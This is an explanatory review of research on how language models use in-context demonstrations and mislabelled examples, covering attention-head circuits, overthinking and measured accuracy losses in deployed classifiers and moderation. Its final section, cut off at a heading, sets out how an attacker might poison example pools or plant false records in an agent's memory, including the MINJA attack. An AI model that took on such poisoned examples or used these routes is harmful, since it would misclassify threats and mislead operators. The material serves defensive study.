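In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied tasks that pair words, such as a country with its capital or a word with its opposite. They recorded each attention head's average output on correct prompts, then patched that average into prompts with shuffled labels, one head at a time. The ten heads that did most to restore the right answer in GPT-J were mainly in its early-middle layers and attended mostly to the labels of the demonstrations. The researchers call the sum of these heads' average outputs a function vector for the task.

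Adding the function vector at a single layer raised GPT-J's accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%, averaged over six tasks. With no demonstrations, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. The tests used only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten good demonstrations. So shuffling had mostly removed information about which task to do. Once the vector supplied that information, the model could do the task even with the wrong pairs still in its prompt. This is close to what Pan and colleagues call task recognition.

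*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single prompt's function vector is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per demonstration. The weights depend partly on how informative each demonstration is. In one test, three of ten demonstrations fitted only one rule, while the other seven fitted two. Those three received 61% of the relevant attention in the intact model, but only 32% when the researchers stopped demonstrations from influencing one another.

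The researchers tentatively suggest that this weighting and averaging might explain why random labels sometimes do little harm. But a mislabelled review can support a false rule without being ambiguous, so there is no obvious reason for the model to give it less weight.

### Label words as anchors

A function vector can be enough to produce an answer the model learned in training, such as a country's capital or a word's opposite. When the answer is an arbitrary label such as "foo", the model has to get it from the prompt.

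Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, found evidence that the label words collect the information the model needs to answer. They stopped the label words in GPT2-XL and GPT-J from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the models' answers considerably, but doing it in the last five hardly changed them. Blocking randomly chosen non-label words instead also had little effect.

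In the deeper layers, the model usually predicted the label that received more attention from the final token. The researchers scored this relationship at about 0.8, where 0.5 means attention is unrelated to the prediction and 1 means it separates the labels perfectly. This is only a correlation, whereas the blocking experiment provides causal evidence. Blocking gave similar results with unrelated labels, so label words don't need a suitable meaning to play their role.

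### One foo/bar prompt, step by step

Gao and Gao worked out what a label word stores and how the model retrieves it. They mainly studied the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, which has 36 layers, numbered from 0. Here is a short prompt in their format:

```
A warm and funny film -> foo
Two hours of tedium -> bar
The cast is superb -> foo
The plot makes no sense -> bar
I would happily watch it again ->
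```

The demonstrations imply the answer "foo". At the first "foo", the residual stream already contains the word's identity. About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23, which Gao and Gao call writers, attend from the label back to "A warm and funny film" and add that sentence's class, so the label token then holds both the label and the class. Later heads use their keys to find the token by its class and their values to copy its label. Gao and Gao call such a token a slot because it works like a memory cell.

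At the arrow after the last review, the model also needs the query's class. Two heads in layers 22 and 23 provide much of this information. When the researchers replaced the query with one of the other class, patching in the outputs of just these two heads reproduced 40% of the change in the margin.

Around ninety heads in the upper layers, called readers, then compare the query's class with the class stored in each slot. In the example, they attend more to the two slots for good reviews and copy "foo" from them. Removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, which is about the average margin on twelve-demonstration prompts. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference.

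The model needs many reader heads because each has only a weak effect on the output, directly contributing no more than 0.2 nats. About a third of what these heads write goes straight to the final probabilities. Attention heads and MLPs in the last six layers process the rest.

#### The gate

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a reader's attention has to go somewhere even when there is no label worth copying. Most of it then goes to the first token of the prompt, which researchers call the attention sink. For the readers to copy labels, the model has to shift their attention away from the sink.

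Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect when a label has occurred before, and other heads carry this signal to the arrow, where it lowers the sink's score. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six.

The share of a reader's attention that falls on the matching slots is

share = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

where N is the number of slots, n the number that match the query's class, L the score of a matching slot, S the score of the sink, and r the contribution of all other tokens. Non-matching slots have a score of zero. In the example, N is 4 and n is 2. Suppose that L is 2 and r is negligible. With S at 4, the matching slots get 21% of the attention. If the gate lowers S to 1, they get 76%. A drop of that size is realistic, since adding the gate signal lowered the sink's score relative to the matching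 slots by between 1.75 and 3.65 nats in the three readers the researchers examined.

They also trained a small transformer from scratch to find out when a gate develops. The gate appeared only when the training data made copying a bad strategy on prompts without repeated labels. With such data, it appeared in every run that learned the task.

The gate may help explain why accuracy collapsed in Liu's prompts with eight identical labels. The repetition would open the gate, and the readers could copy only that label because every slot would hold it. Gao and Gao did not test such prompts.

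#### The brakes

Readers favour slots near the end of the prompt. Twenty-four heads in layers 22 to 34, the brakes, counteract this by making the most recent label ("bar" in the example) less likely. Removing them raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, but the model then favoured whichever label came last. The recency bias in the behavioural experiments could therefore arise because the brakes don't fully offset the readers, though Gao and Gao did not study the models used in those experiments.

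### What a wrong label changes

The table shows what the four slots would contain with correct labels, with one mistake and with a full flip.

| Sentence | Class stored as the key | Correct label | First label wrong | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm and funny film | good | foo | bar | bar |
| Two hours of tedium | bad | bar | bar | foo |
| The cast is superb | good | foo | foo | bar |
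| The plot makes no sense | bad | bar | bar | foo |

The class column stays the same because the writers take the class from the sentence, which has not changed. Only the stored label differs, so the readers find the first slot as easily as before but copy the wrong label from it.

Gao and Gao confirmed this by swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout a twelve-demonstration prompt, then patching the resulting values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 into the original run. The patch reproduced 86% of the swap's effect on the margin. In a second experiment, on the eight readers that separated the classes most sharply, the swapped values moved the margin 2.16 nats towards the other label, while the swapped keys moved it 0.56 nats the opposite way.

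The other experiment used prompts with six demonstrations, kept the labels unchanged, and replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class. This time the effect came from the keys. In the same eight readers, the new keys moved the margin 0.55 nats towards the other label, while the new values moved it 0.10 nats away from that label. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class and length had almost no effect, so the slot's key seems to reflect the sentence's class rather than its exact content.

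This lookup does not check whether a label suits its sentence, which would explain several of the behavioural results. When the labels are random, the slots for good reviews contain a mixture of "foo" and "bar", so the readers copy conflicting labels and the model becomes less certain, as Kossen and colleagues found. When every label is flipped, the slots for good reviews all contain the same label again. The readers can then retrieve the flipped label as reliably as they retrieved the correct one, provided that the label words have no meaning of their own that interferes.

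The lookup also limits what a model can learn from demonstrations. The model never learned some rules, such as one based on the third letter of a word, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. It did not appear to represent the classes these rules use in a usable form, so the writers had nothing to store. When the researchers wrote the class into the slots by hand, accuracy on prompts with these rules rose from 50% to 71%.

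### Why larger models follow flipped labels further

When labels have a meaning of their own, such as "animal" and "food", the readers still account for the part of the margin that depends on the demonstrations, though the model uses many more heads to copy a familiar word than an arbitrary one. The part that depends on word meaning comes mostly from outside the lookup. Knocking out the MLPs outside the circuit reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels and 1.1 nats with symbols.

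Some heads reduce this influence of word meaning. Gao and Gao identified them by testing whether removing a head increases the part of the margin due to word meaning. They call these heads brakes too, although they used a different test to identify the other brakes. The table gives the number of readers and of these word-meaning brakes in four Qwen3 base models. The strengths are sums of the effects of removing each head individually.

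| Model size | Readers | Strength of readers (nats) | Brakes on word meaning | Strength of brakes (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 70 | 2.08 | 23 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 48 | 2.60 | 24 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 89 | 4.69 | 54 | 3.61 |
| 8 billion | 103 | 5.94 | 74 | 4.03 |

Readers and brakes both get stronger as models get larger. Stronger readers increase the influence of the demonstrations, and stronger brakes restrain the influence of word meaning, so larger models are more likely to follow flipped labels. The smallest model already has all the parts, so in this family, following flipped labels doesn't depend on a mechanism that only large models have.

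In Gao and Gao's results, the readers and the brakes both rise with the flipped-label margin, although the researchers single out only the brakes. The margin grew most between the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, where the readers gained 1.25 nats and the brakes only 0.42. Four models are too few to separate two influences that grow together. The researchers also tested 288 heads in each of the smaller models and 640 in each of the larger ones, so the larger models had more heads to count. The gate's strength did not follow model size, so it is unlikely to explain the trend.

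#### How far the circuit extends

The causal evidence covers short sentences, two classes and at most twelve demonstrations, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Longer prompts may work differently. The formula for a reader head's attention failed on prompts with eighteen demonstrations, because each head divided a roughly fixed total among the matching slots, however many there were. One head put 18% of its attention on the matching slots when there were six and 19% when there were nine.

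The same steps appeared in two other base models, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, but with different heads and strengths. Llama's gate was much weaker than Qwen3's. Llama still output a label on 67% of prompts in which no label repeated, compared with 10% for Qwen3.

To check that they had found enough of the circuit, Gao and Gao kept 189 heads and the late MLPs in the 4-billion-parameter model and replaced the outputs of all the other heads at the arrow. With symbol labels, the margin was at least as large as in the intact model. With word labels, the same heads preserved 79% of the demonstrations' influence in the instruction-tuned version, so tuning had kept most of the mechanism. Because the test leaves the rest of the prompt untouched, it covers how the model retrieves labels from the slots but not how it builds the slots.

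### Stopping a model partway through

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, examined what happens inside models when every demonstration's label is flipped to a wrong one. They used 14 classification datasets and up to 40 demonstrations. They calibrated the answers, so in a two-class task an answer counted as correct if the right label's probability was above its median for the dataset.

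The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer. Accuracy with correct demonstrations and accuracy with wrong ones rose together through the early layers, then diverged. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset. After that, accuracy kept improving with correct labels but declined with wrong ones, a decline the researchers call overthinking. The table gives average accuracy, where "stopped early" means after layer 30 of 48 for GPT2-XL, 16 of 28 for GPT-J and 32 of 44 for GPT-NeoX.

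| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, stopped early | Wrong labels, late heads removed | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

For GPT-J, stopping early recovered about 10 points when the labels were wrong and lost less than 2 when they were right. Removing only the late attention heads worked equally well, but removing only the late MLPs recovered almost nothing, so the attention heads must cause the decline. The other two models benefited much less. GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.5.

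The researchers then looked for individual heads that attend to the labels of earlier examples from the query's class. They picked the five GPT-J heads that did this most on a toy task of sorting objects into categories. On that task, these heads raised the wrong label's score by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. Removing them closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, averaged over the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct demonstrations by only about a point. When only half the labels were wrong, removing the heads closed 15% of a smaller gap (12 points at 40 demonstrations, compared with 28 when every label was wrong).

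Halawi and colleagues call these false induction heads, although the false labels come from the prompt. The heads appear to do the same thing as Gao and Gao's readers, which copy correct labels as readily as incorrect ones. GPT-J can probably do ordinary tasks without them because it can answer from its prior. If the labels were arbitrary, removing heads of this kind would probably leave a model unable to do the task.

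### One wrong demonstration among several correct ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, used two tasks where the model has no useful prior. In one, a question mark stands for addition, subtraction or multiplication, and the model must infer which from examples such as "4 ? 5 = 9". In the other, it must infer what invented words mean. They tested four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on prompts containing four to eight demonstrations, exactly one of which was corrupted. For example, the corrupted one might read "7 ? 2 = 5" when all the others used addition.

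This single error lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58. For comparison, at the average slope that Yoo and colleagues measured in classification, one wrong label in four would lower accuracy by about 8 points, and one in eight by about 4. The lack of a useful prior probably explains much of the difference.

On the arithmetic task, when the corrupted example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer usually followed the minority rule rather than being an unrelated error. It did so in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B, even though the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and the Qwen3 models ran in their extended thinking mode. Reasoning before answering therefore does not guarantee that a model will detect a bad example, at least at these sizes.

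The researchers identified two groups of heads that contribute to the errors. Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend strongly to particular positions in the prompt, and their output changes a lot when the example there is wrong. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, lower their support for the correct rule relative to the corrupted one when the prompt contains a single wrong example. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on corrupted arithmetic prompts after removing eight heads of each kind.

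| Model | Vulnerability heads removed | Susceptible heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.9% | +8.4% | −2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.9% | +1.9% | −2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% | −2.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% | −2.6% |

Removing either the susceptible heads or the vulnerability heads helped, but in Qwen3-4B the gains were close to the margin of error. The susceptible heads seem to be more general, since ten of the top twenty in that model were the same for both tasks, compared with four of the top twenty vulnerability heads.

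Jiao and colleagues also argue that the models encode both rules in their early and middle layers and fail to resolve the conflict later. Part of their evidence is a linear probe, a simple classifier that they trained to detect from the model's activations whether a rule appeared in any of the demonstrations, even one out of four. If the probe detects the corrupted rule, that shows that the activations reflect the bad example, but not that the model treats both rules as candidates for the answer.

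### Whether the model overwrites a right answer

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model given wrong demonstrations "knows" the right answer and then imitates the wrong one. Their data partly support this. In GPT-J, a net total of about one query in ten went from right at layer 16 to wrong at the final layer, and the knockouts show that late attention heads caused the change. In Llama-2-7B, the prediction at layer 19 was more accurate than the final one on all 14 datasets. Liu similarly found that later layers of Llama-3.2-1B reversed a correct preference.

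However, wrong labels had already lowered accuracy by layer 16, where it was 64.0% with correct labels and 47.7% with wrong ones. That gap accounts for 16 of the final 28 points of difference. If GPT-J had computed the answer regardless of the labels and overwritten it later, the two figures would have been about equal. They were similar before layer 13, but accuracy was still rising then. For most of the queries that GPT-J got wrong because of the wrong labels, it may never have fully computed the right answer.

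When the logit lens gives the right label at a middle layer, the residual stream already represents that label more strongly than the others, in the form that the output step uses. This result alone doesn't show that the model's answer is fixed by that layer, or that later layers use the label.

An incorrect reading is even harder to interpret, because a model may represent the same information differently at different depths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens favoured some words over others until nearly the last layer of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and that it gave poor predictions for BLOOM and OPT 125M. The paper introduces the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer. Halawi and colleagues also found overthinking in BLOOM-560M with the tuned lens, so the effect is probably not an artefact of the logit lens. But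 the effect depends on the prompt. GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell in ten of the 15 prompt formats for the film-review task, while four formats showed no such pattern.

The early right answers seem to come from the prior. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" and gave the model wrong demonstrations, stopping early no longer beat chance. Nothing about "A" itself makes it the wrong label for a good review, so the middle layers had no basis for a right answer. This suggests that the late heads in GPT-J override the usual meaning of the label words.

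The prior does not always come first. Gao and Gao concluded that word meaning enters in the late layers of their models, where it competes with the labels that the readers retrieve. Jiao and colleagues' logit-lens results also look more like competition than overwriting. With one bad example in the prompt, the probabilities of the correct and corrupted rules both rose in the late layers from near zero, reaching 0.39 and 0.22 respectively in the case they print.

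The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that a model which calls a good review "negative" after flipped demonstrations can still represent the review as good. In Gao and Gao's circuit, the readers need the query's class to find a matching slot, whether or not the labels are flipped. That information helps the model retrieve the flipped label, and the model may never have favoured "positive" as its answer.

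## Mislabelled examples in deployed classifiers

Gao and Gao's circuit copies the label of a matching example whether or not that label suits the text. In a deployed classifier, the label may come from a hurried annotator, another model or an old log, and nobody reads most of the prompts the system assembles. The harm from accidental errors depends on where the examples come from, how the errors are distributed and which model receives them.

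### Where the examples come from

The simplest system uses a fixed prompt, in which a developer's few examples are sent with every request. If one of five examples has the wrong label, that error is present for every query. Model-graded evaluation, in which one language model marks the answers of another, can work this way. If one of the sample gradings passes a fluent but wrong answer, the grader may become too lenient towards fluent errors. A comparison of two systems would then favour the one that makes more of these errors.

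Other systems retrieve the examples most similar to each query from a pool. A wrong label then affects only queries that resemble the mislabelled text, but it affects them strongly, because models tend to copy labels from similar examples. Mishra and colleagues found 52 texts with conflicting labels across their three training sets of political texts. Unless something outside the text justified the difference, at least one label in each case was wrong. Searching for conflicting labels finds errors only in texts that appear more than once.

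Another model may have produced the labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes moderation as a field where labels are scarce, policies change, and expert annotation is expensive or slow. These conditions make machine labelling attractive, but a model that mislabels one kind of text will probably do so every time. Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't correct the mistakes they share.

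Finally, mislabelled examples can come from logged decisions. A ticket-routing system might use old support tickets as examples, each labelled with the queue where it was closed. If staff solved a misrouted ticket instead of transferring it, its label is the wrong queue. If the log includes the classifier's own decisions, a ticket it misrouted can become an example for routing similar tickets.

Labels in a log can also become wrong when the policy changes. Mishra and colleagues tested a similar case with reports of political violence in Pakistan. They swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism" in the prompt but left the old labels on the retrieved examples. Scored against the new definitions, Mistral-7B reached a weighted F1 (the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size) of 0.37, and Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.39. Relabelling the same examples to match the new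 definitions raised the scores to 0.74 and 0.79. A team that rewrites its policy but keeps its old examples may therefore continue to enforce much of the old policy.

Correct written definitions also did little to offset wrong labels. When the labels of those two categories were swapped in the examples, Mistral-7B scored 0.41 without the definitions and 0.46 with them, compared with 0.77 when the definitions and labels were both correct.

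On two of the three datasets, a vote among the labels of the retrieved examples, with no language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that retrieval brought. When those labels all agreed, the vote did as well as the language models or better. The models improved on the vote most when the leading labels had similar support. A consistent labelling error makes the retrieved labels agree, so it occurs where the model is least likely to improve on the vote.

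### Developers' guidance on examples

Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering* (2025) states that Claude 4.x and similar models "pay very close attention to details in examples", and advises developers to make sure that examples match the behaviour they want. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. It recommends varying them enough that Claude doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

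The advice on numbers is less settled. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation recommended three to five examples and equated more examples with better performance. The November 2025 guide recommends starting with one and adding more only if the output still falls short. More examples also mean more chances of an error. If 5% of labels are wrong, independently of one another, a prompt with five examples has a 23% chance of containing at least one wrong label, and a prompt with 20 has a 64% chance. (A single error among 20 usually matters less than one among five, of course.)

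This guidance covers patterns in the examples, but it does not discuss wrong labels or give measurements. It suggests that wrong labels remain a problem for current models, since a model that is sensitive to small details in its examples is presumably sensitive to their labels too.

### Bodner's tests of decision models

Bodner's November 2026 study provides the most direct measurements. It covers "typed decision models", which take a text, an instruction and a closed list of options, and return a probability for each option. Most of the work used Jev 1.13, a hosted model from TypeSafe. Bodner then repeated the main tests on models from Perplexity, OpenAI, Microsoft, Liquid and others.

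The study used 12 datasets. Eight were public:

- Banking77, CLINC150 and MASSIVE, for recognising what a user wants
- a set of financial-news tweets, sorted by topic
- CFPB, a set of consumer complaints sorted by financial product
- LEDGAR, for classifying legal clauses
- ToxicChat, for detecting toxic prompts
- MetaTool, for choosing the right software tool

The other four were private and synthetic. One contained support tickets from an invented research facility, which makes it the closest match to ticket routing.

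For each query, the system found the 20 most similar texts in the pool and showed at most three per label (ten for yes/no tasks). It put each example in the description of the option it was labelled with. Bodner compared this with a "bare call", the same request without examples.

Bodner ran ten rounds of experiments, with 198 planned tests in all, and fixed the items, tests and decision rules before each round. A result counted as confirmed only if it passed a correction for multiple tests and held up when Bodner resampled whole classes instead of individual items. Resampling classes matters because a change may help some classes and hurt others, so 1,000 queries from 20 classes provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones. In a check where the true average effect was zero, resampling items gave false alarms 38% to 46% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Resampling classes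 in the standard way brought this below 9%.

### Errors in 10%, 30% and 50% of the pool

The pool-noise test used new queries from CLINC150, LEDGAR and MetaTool. Bodner replaced a share of the pool's labels with either uniform errors, which could be any wrong class, or confusable errors, which came from the three classes whose texts were most similar, on average, to those of the true class. Confusable errors are probably closer to real annotation mistakes, since people seldom label a query about a lost card as a mortgage enquiry.

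The table shows the effect on Jev's accuracy, in percentage points. The rows for 10% and 50% cover only CLINC150 and MetaTool.

| Wrong labels in the pool | Uniform errors, compared with a clean pool | Confusable errors, compared with a clean pool | Confusable errors, compared with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.4 | −1.8 | +8.1 |
| 30% | −3.9 | −7.0 | +0.7 |
| 50% | −10.2 | −19.3 | −9.4 |

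With 10% of the labels wrong, including examples still helped substantially. At 30%, wrong labels that were easily confused with the correct ones removed almost all of the benefit, and the remaining 0.7-point gain was within the margin of error. At 50%, including the examples clearly hurt performance.

Wrong labels do more harm on queries where the model is uncertain, which are also the ones where a team has most reason to add examples. With 30% confusable errors, Jev lost 15.5 points on queries where the highest probability it gave any label without examples had been between 0.5 and 0.8, but only 5.3 points where it had been above 0.8.

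The other six models lost 12.6 points on average at 30% confusable noise, but the size of the loss varied greatly between them. The last column below is the sum of the other two, calculated before rounding.

| Model | Clean examples, compared with none | 30% confusable errors, compared with clean | Noisy examples, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | +7.7 | −7.0 | +0.7 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | +4.0 | −4.4 | −0.4 |
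| Perplexity Decider Flash | −14.5 | −4.5 | −19.1 |
| OpenAI Decisions | +7.2 | −7.0 | +0.2 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +3.2 | −10.7 | −7.5 |
| Liquid d1-ultra | +1.1 | −29.0 | −27.9 |
| Kev-4B | +5.6 | −20.2 | −14.5 |

Two models account for much of the average loss. The median loss among the six models was about 9 points, and three lost no more than Jev did. All six losses were confirmed, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its typical size.

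With mislabelled examples, four models scored 7.5 to 27.9 points lower than they did with no examples. Clean examples had already lowered Decider Flash's accuracy by 14.5 points, so wrong labels were not the main reason for its drop. On the legal clauses, it scored 93% without examples and 39% with correctly labelled ones, yet wrong labels raised its score again. Bodner could not explain this. In one test on legal clauses, D1-ultra scored 31% with two wrong labels and 87% with three, so some of its 29-point loss may come from a quirk of that model.

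Both models also did much worse on the private support tickets when given correctly labelled examples. Decider Flash fell from 94.8% to 52.8% and d1-ultra from 90.6% to 53.2%. A team that routes tickets with such a model should therefore compare its performance with and without examples before worrying about mislabelled ones.

### Lost evidence and false evidence

A wrong label removes a correct example and adds evidence for another class, as one banking query from the study shows. Without examples, Jev gave 68% to the wrong option "top_up_failed". With three correctly labelled examples, it gave 99% to the right option. With wrong labels on the same three texts, it gave 82% to a different wrong option, "pending_top_up". A system that sent only cases below 80% to a human reviewer would not send this one.

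To separate the two effects, Bodner took 1,057 queries whose prompts contained exactly three correctly labelled examples of the query's correct class. Bodner then tested each query with one, two or all three of those examples removed, given different wrong labels, or given the same wrong label. The table shows the change in Jev's accuracy, in points, calculated from the differences Bodner reports.

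| Examples changed | Deleted | Relabelled to different wrong classes | Relabelled to one wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.8 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| 2 | −5.6 | −15.0 | −21.2 |
| 3 | −19.4 | −47.0 | −67.2 |

Averaged over the three rows, deleting examples lowered the score by 13.1 points less than relabelling them to different classes did. That difference is the effect of the false evidence. Relabelling them all to one rival class lowered the score by another 13.2 points, averaged over the rows with two and three changes. Bodner calls this further drop the one-rival penalty and regards it as a form of majority-label bias.

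When all three examples were changed, 19.4 of the 67.2 points came from losing evidence, 27.6 from adding false evidence and 20.2 from concentrating that false evidence on one class. Losing the last correct example did far more harm than losing the one before it (13.9 points against 3.8), presumably because no correct example was left to counter the examples of other classes.

Bodner also tried to predict these losses with a simple formula that adds Jev's initial bias toward each option to a count of the examples supporting it, weighted by their similarity to the query. The formula predicted only about half of the one-rival penalty. Two examples that agree on the wrong answer seem to have more than twice the effect of one.

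The table helps explain why 10% noise does so little. If each of three labels has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, fewer than 3% of prompts contain two or more errors, compared with about 22% at 30% noise. At 30% noise, weighting the losses in the table by how often each number of errors occurs gives an expected loss of 6.0 points if the errors are spread over different classes and 7.7 if they all fall on one. The measured loss was 7.0. The close match is partly luck, because the datasets differed and the noisy pool also contained errors in the examples of other classes. Still, on this estimate, the 22% of prompts with at least two errors account for more than two-thirds of the loss.

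The effect of wrong labels also depended on where the examples appeared. When Bodner moved the examples from the option descriptions to a separate block of text, Jev's one-rival penalty fell from 13.2 to 6.8 points. The same move reduced the penalty for three of the six other models but increased it for two. Bodner did not repeat this comparison with a noisy pool.

### The chat model and the limits of the study

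Bodner sent the same requests to one general chat model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, presenting the options as lettered choices and recording the probability the model gave each letter. Clean examples raised its accuracy by 12.2 points. Confusable noise at 30% lowered it by 11.7 points, cancelling nearly all of the benefit, as with Jev. The one-rival penalty was 10.2 points.

This suggests that the harm is not specific to decision models, but the evidence is limited. The chat model ran on only one dataset, the 399 tool-choice queries, and it shares its base model with OpenAI Decisions, so it is hardly independent. The test also limited replies to 16 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning.

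On the private datasets, 30% confusable noise lowered Jev's score by 7.8 points and the other six models' scores by an average of 14.1. No model could have seen these texts in training, so memorisation of benchmarks is unlikely to explain the drop. The one-rival penalty was less consistent on these datasets. It reversed for Kev-4B, and its average over the six models was 3.3 points, compared with 6.3 on public data.

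The effect of wrong labels can also change when a vendor updates a model. In another test with three wrong labels, Jev 1.14 lost 3.7 points more than Jev 1.13 on the same queries. A team that has measured its system's tolerance for label errors would need to measure it again after an upgrade.

Bodner designed and approved the whole study alone, and AI agents ran the analyses. Only one of the ten plans was publicly archived before its run, and it was not the plan for the pool-noise test. Most pools had equal numbers of examples per class, which may overstate how useful examples are in practice. With complaints from 2025 as the pool and complaints from 2026 as the queries, examples improved Jev's accuracy by only 0.05 points, which would leave almost no margin for labelling errors.

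### One annotator's mistake in a moderation pool

Bodner's errors were random and independent, but real annotators often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a platform sorts comments into "allowed", "spam", "harassment" and "threat", and the annotator responsible for threats labels every veiled threat ("I know where you park") as harassment. If veiled threats make up 1% of the pool, 99% of the labels can still be right.

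Retrieval picks the texts most similar to a new comment. For a veiled threat, these are likely to be old veiled threats, so the prompt may contain three examples with the same wrong label. When it did in Bodner's test, accuracy fell by 67 points. The table applies this loss to 10,000 comments, assuming the classifier was 95% accurate on every kind of comment before the error.

| Comments | Number | Correct with a clean pool | Correct with the annotator's error |
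|---|---|---|---|
| Veiled threats | 100 | 95 | 28 |
| Open threats | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Everything else | 9,800 | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 9,433 |

Overall accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.3%, while the share of threats the system catches falls from 95% to 61.5%. A test on 1,000 comments would probably miss the drop in accuracy, because chance alone moves the score by about 0.7 points. The sample would also contain only about ten veiled threats.

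Mislabelled examples may even raise measured accuracy. Suppose the same annotator labelled the test set, and the classifier answers "harassment" whenever it misses a veiled threat. The test would count 72 veiled threats as correct with the faulty pool, because the model repeats the annotator's mistake, but only five with a clean pool. Measured accuracy would be 94.8% with the faulty pool and 94.1% with the clean one, so the team would have a reason to keep the errors.

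Results on real moderation data give some support for looking beyond average accuracy. In an exploratory test on ToxicChat, Bodner found that Jev's accuracy fell by 1.2 points when 30% of the labels were wrong. Toxic prompts are rare in this dataset, so a small overall drop could hide a larger one on those prompts, and Bodner did not report how the noise affected them. In another experiment on the same dataset, a change to the system lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, but the share of "toxic" verdicts that were right fell by 7.3 points.

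### Past decisions as examples in moderation and grading

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, gave Jev and another decision model, Laya, the five most similar past cases with their outcomes. On Reddit and Facebook rules, these cases improved Jev's choice of the exact rule by 5.2 to 22.2 points. On Bluesky posts, they raised its accuracy at classifying content as safe or unsafe from 84.0% to 86.7%.

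Laya often got worse. On one set of tweets, its accuracy at detecting offensive posts fell from 74.5% to 52.9%. On HateXplain, another set of social-media posts, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 43.3%, but F1 for the offensive class rose from 57.3% to 59.3%, so a team tracking only F1 would have seen an improvement. Laya flagged far more posts as offensive, including more of the offensive ones but also many harmless ones, and F1 doesn't count harmless posts correctly left unflagged.

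Mazzoni and Failla did not add wrong labels, and they removed posts with contradictory annotations from four of their five datasets. A platform's raw log would be messier. Their Reddit data pairs each comment that broke a rule with one that the benchmark treats as compliant, but in a live log, a comment that moderators never saw could look just like one they had approved.

Removing contradictions also cannot correct a mistake that annotators made consistently. In most of these tests, the past cases and the answers used for scoring came from the same annotated collection, so a consistent mistake would appear in both, and a model would score higher for repeating it. Mazzoni and Failla warn that past decisions may reproduce historical inconsistency or bias, but consistent bias would not be detectable from their benchmark scores.

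Models that grade answers face a similar risk. When a model marks answers as right or wrong, mislabelled examples all support the same alternative to the true label, because there is only one other class. Past marks may also be mostly "correct", as they were in the reasoning-step task from *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*. If human markers tend to miss errors, they add still more "correct" labels, and they add them to the flawed answers that the model has to learn to recognise. None of Bodner's 12 datasets involves grading, so results on them don't measure the size of this effect.

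## Deliberate tampering with examples

The annotator who labelled every veiled threat as harassment could have done so on purpose, and the moderation system would have failed in the same way. Deliberate errors differ from accidental ones mainly in where they fall. In Bodner's tests, a few scattered errors did little harm, but several matching errors in a single prompt did a great deal. An attacker with enough access to the system can try to put matching errors in the same prompt.

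| What the attacker can write | Who might have this access | What control over labels adds |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt | A dishonest developer or an intruder | Little, because the attacker can also rewrite the instructions |
| Entries in the example pool | An annotator, or a contributor to a shared dataset | Influence over similar queries, without access to the instructions |
| A document or memory that the system later retrieves | The author of a web page or an email | A false record that looks like ordinary data |
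| Only the query | Any user | Nothing, unless the system stores the query and its outcome as a later example |

Many systems store such records. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, MINJA, that put false records into an agent's memory through ordinary queries and feedback. A user who at first controls only the query can therefore gain some control over what the model reads later.

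### Editing examples or editing instructions

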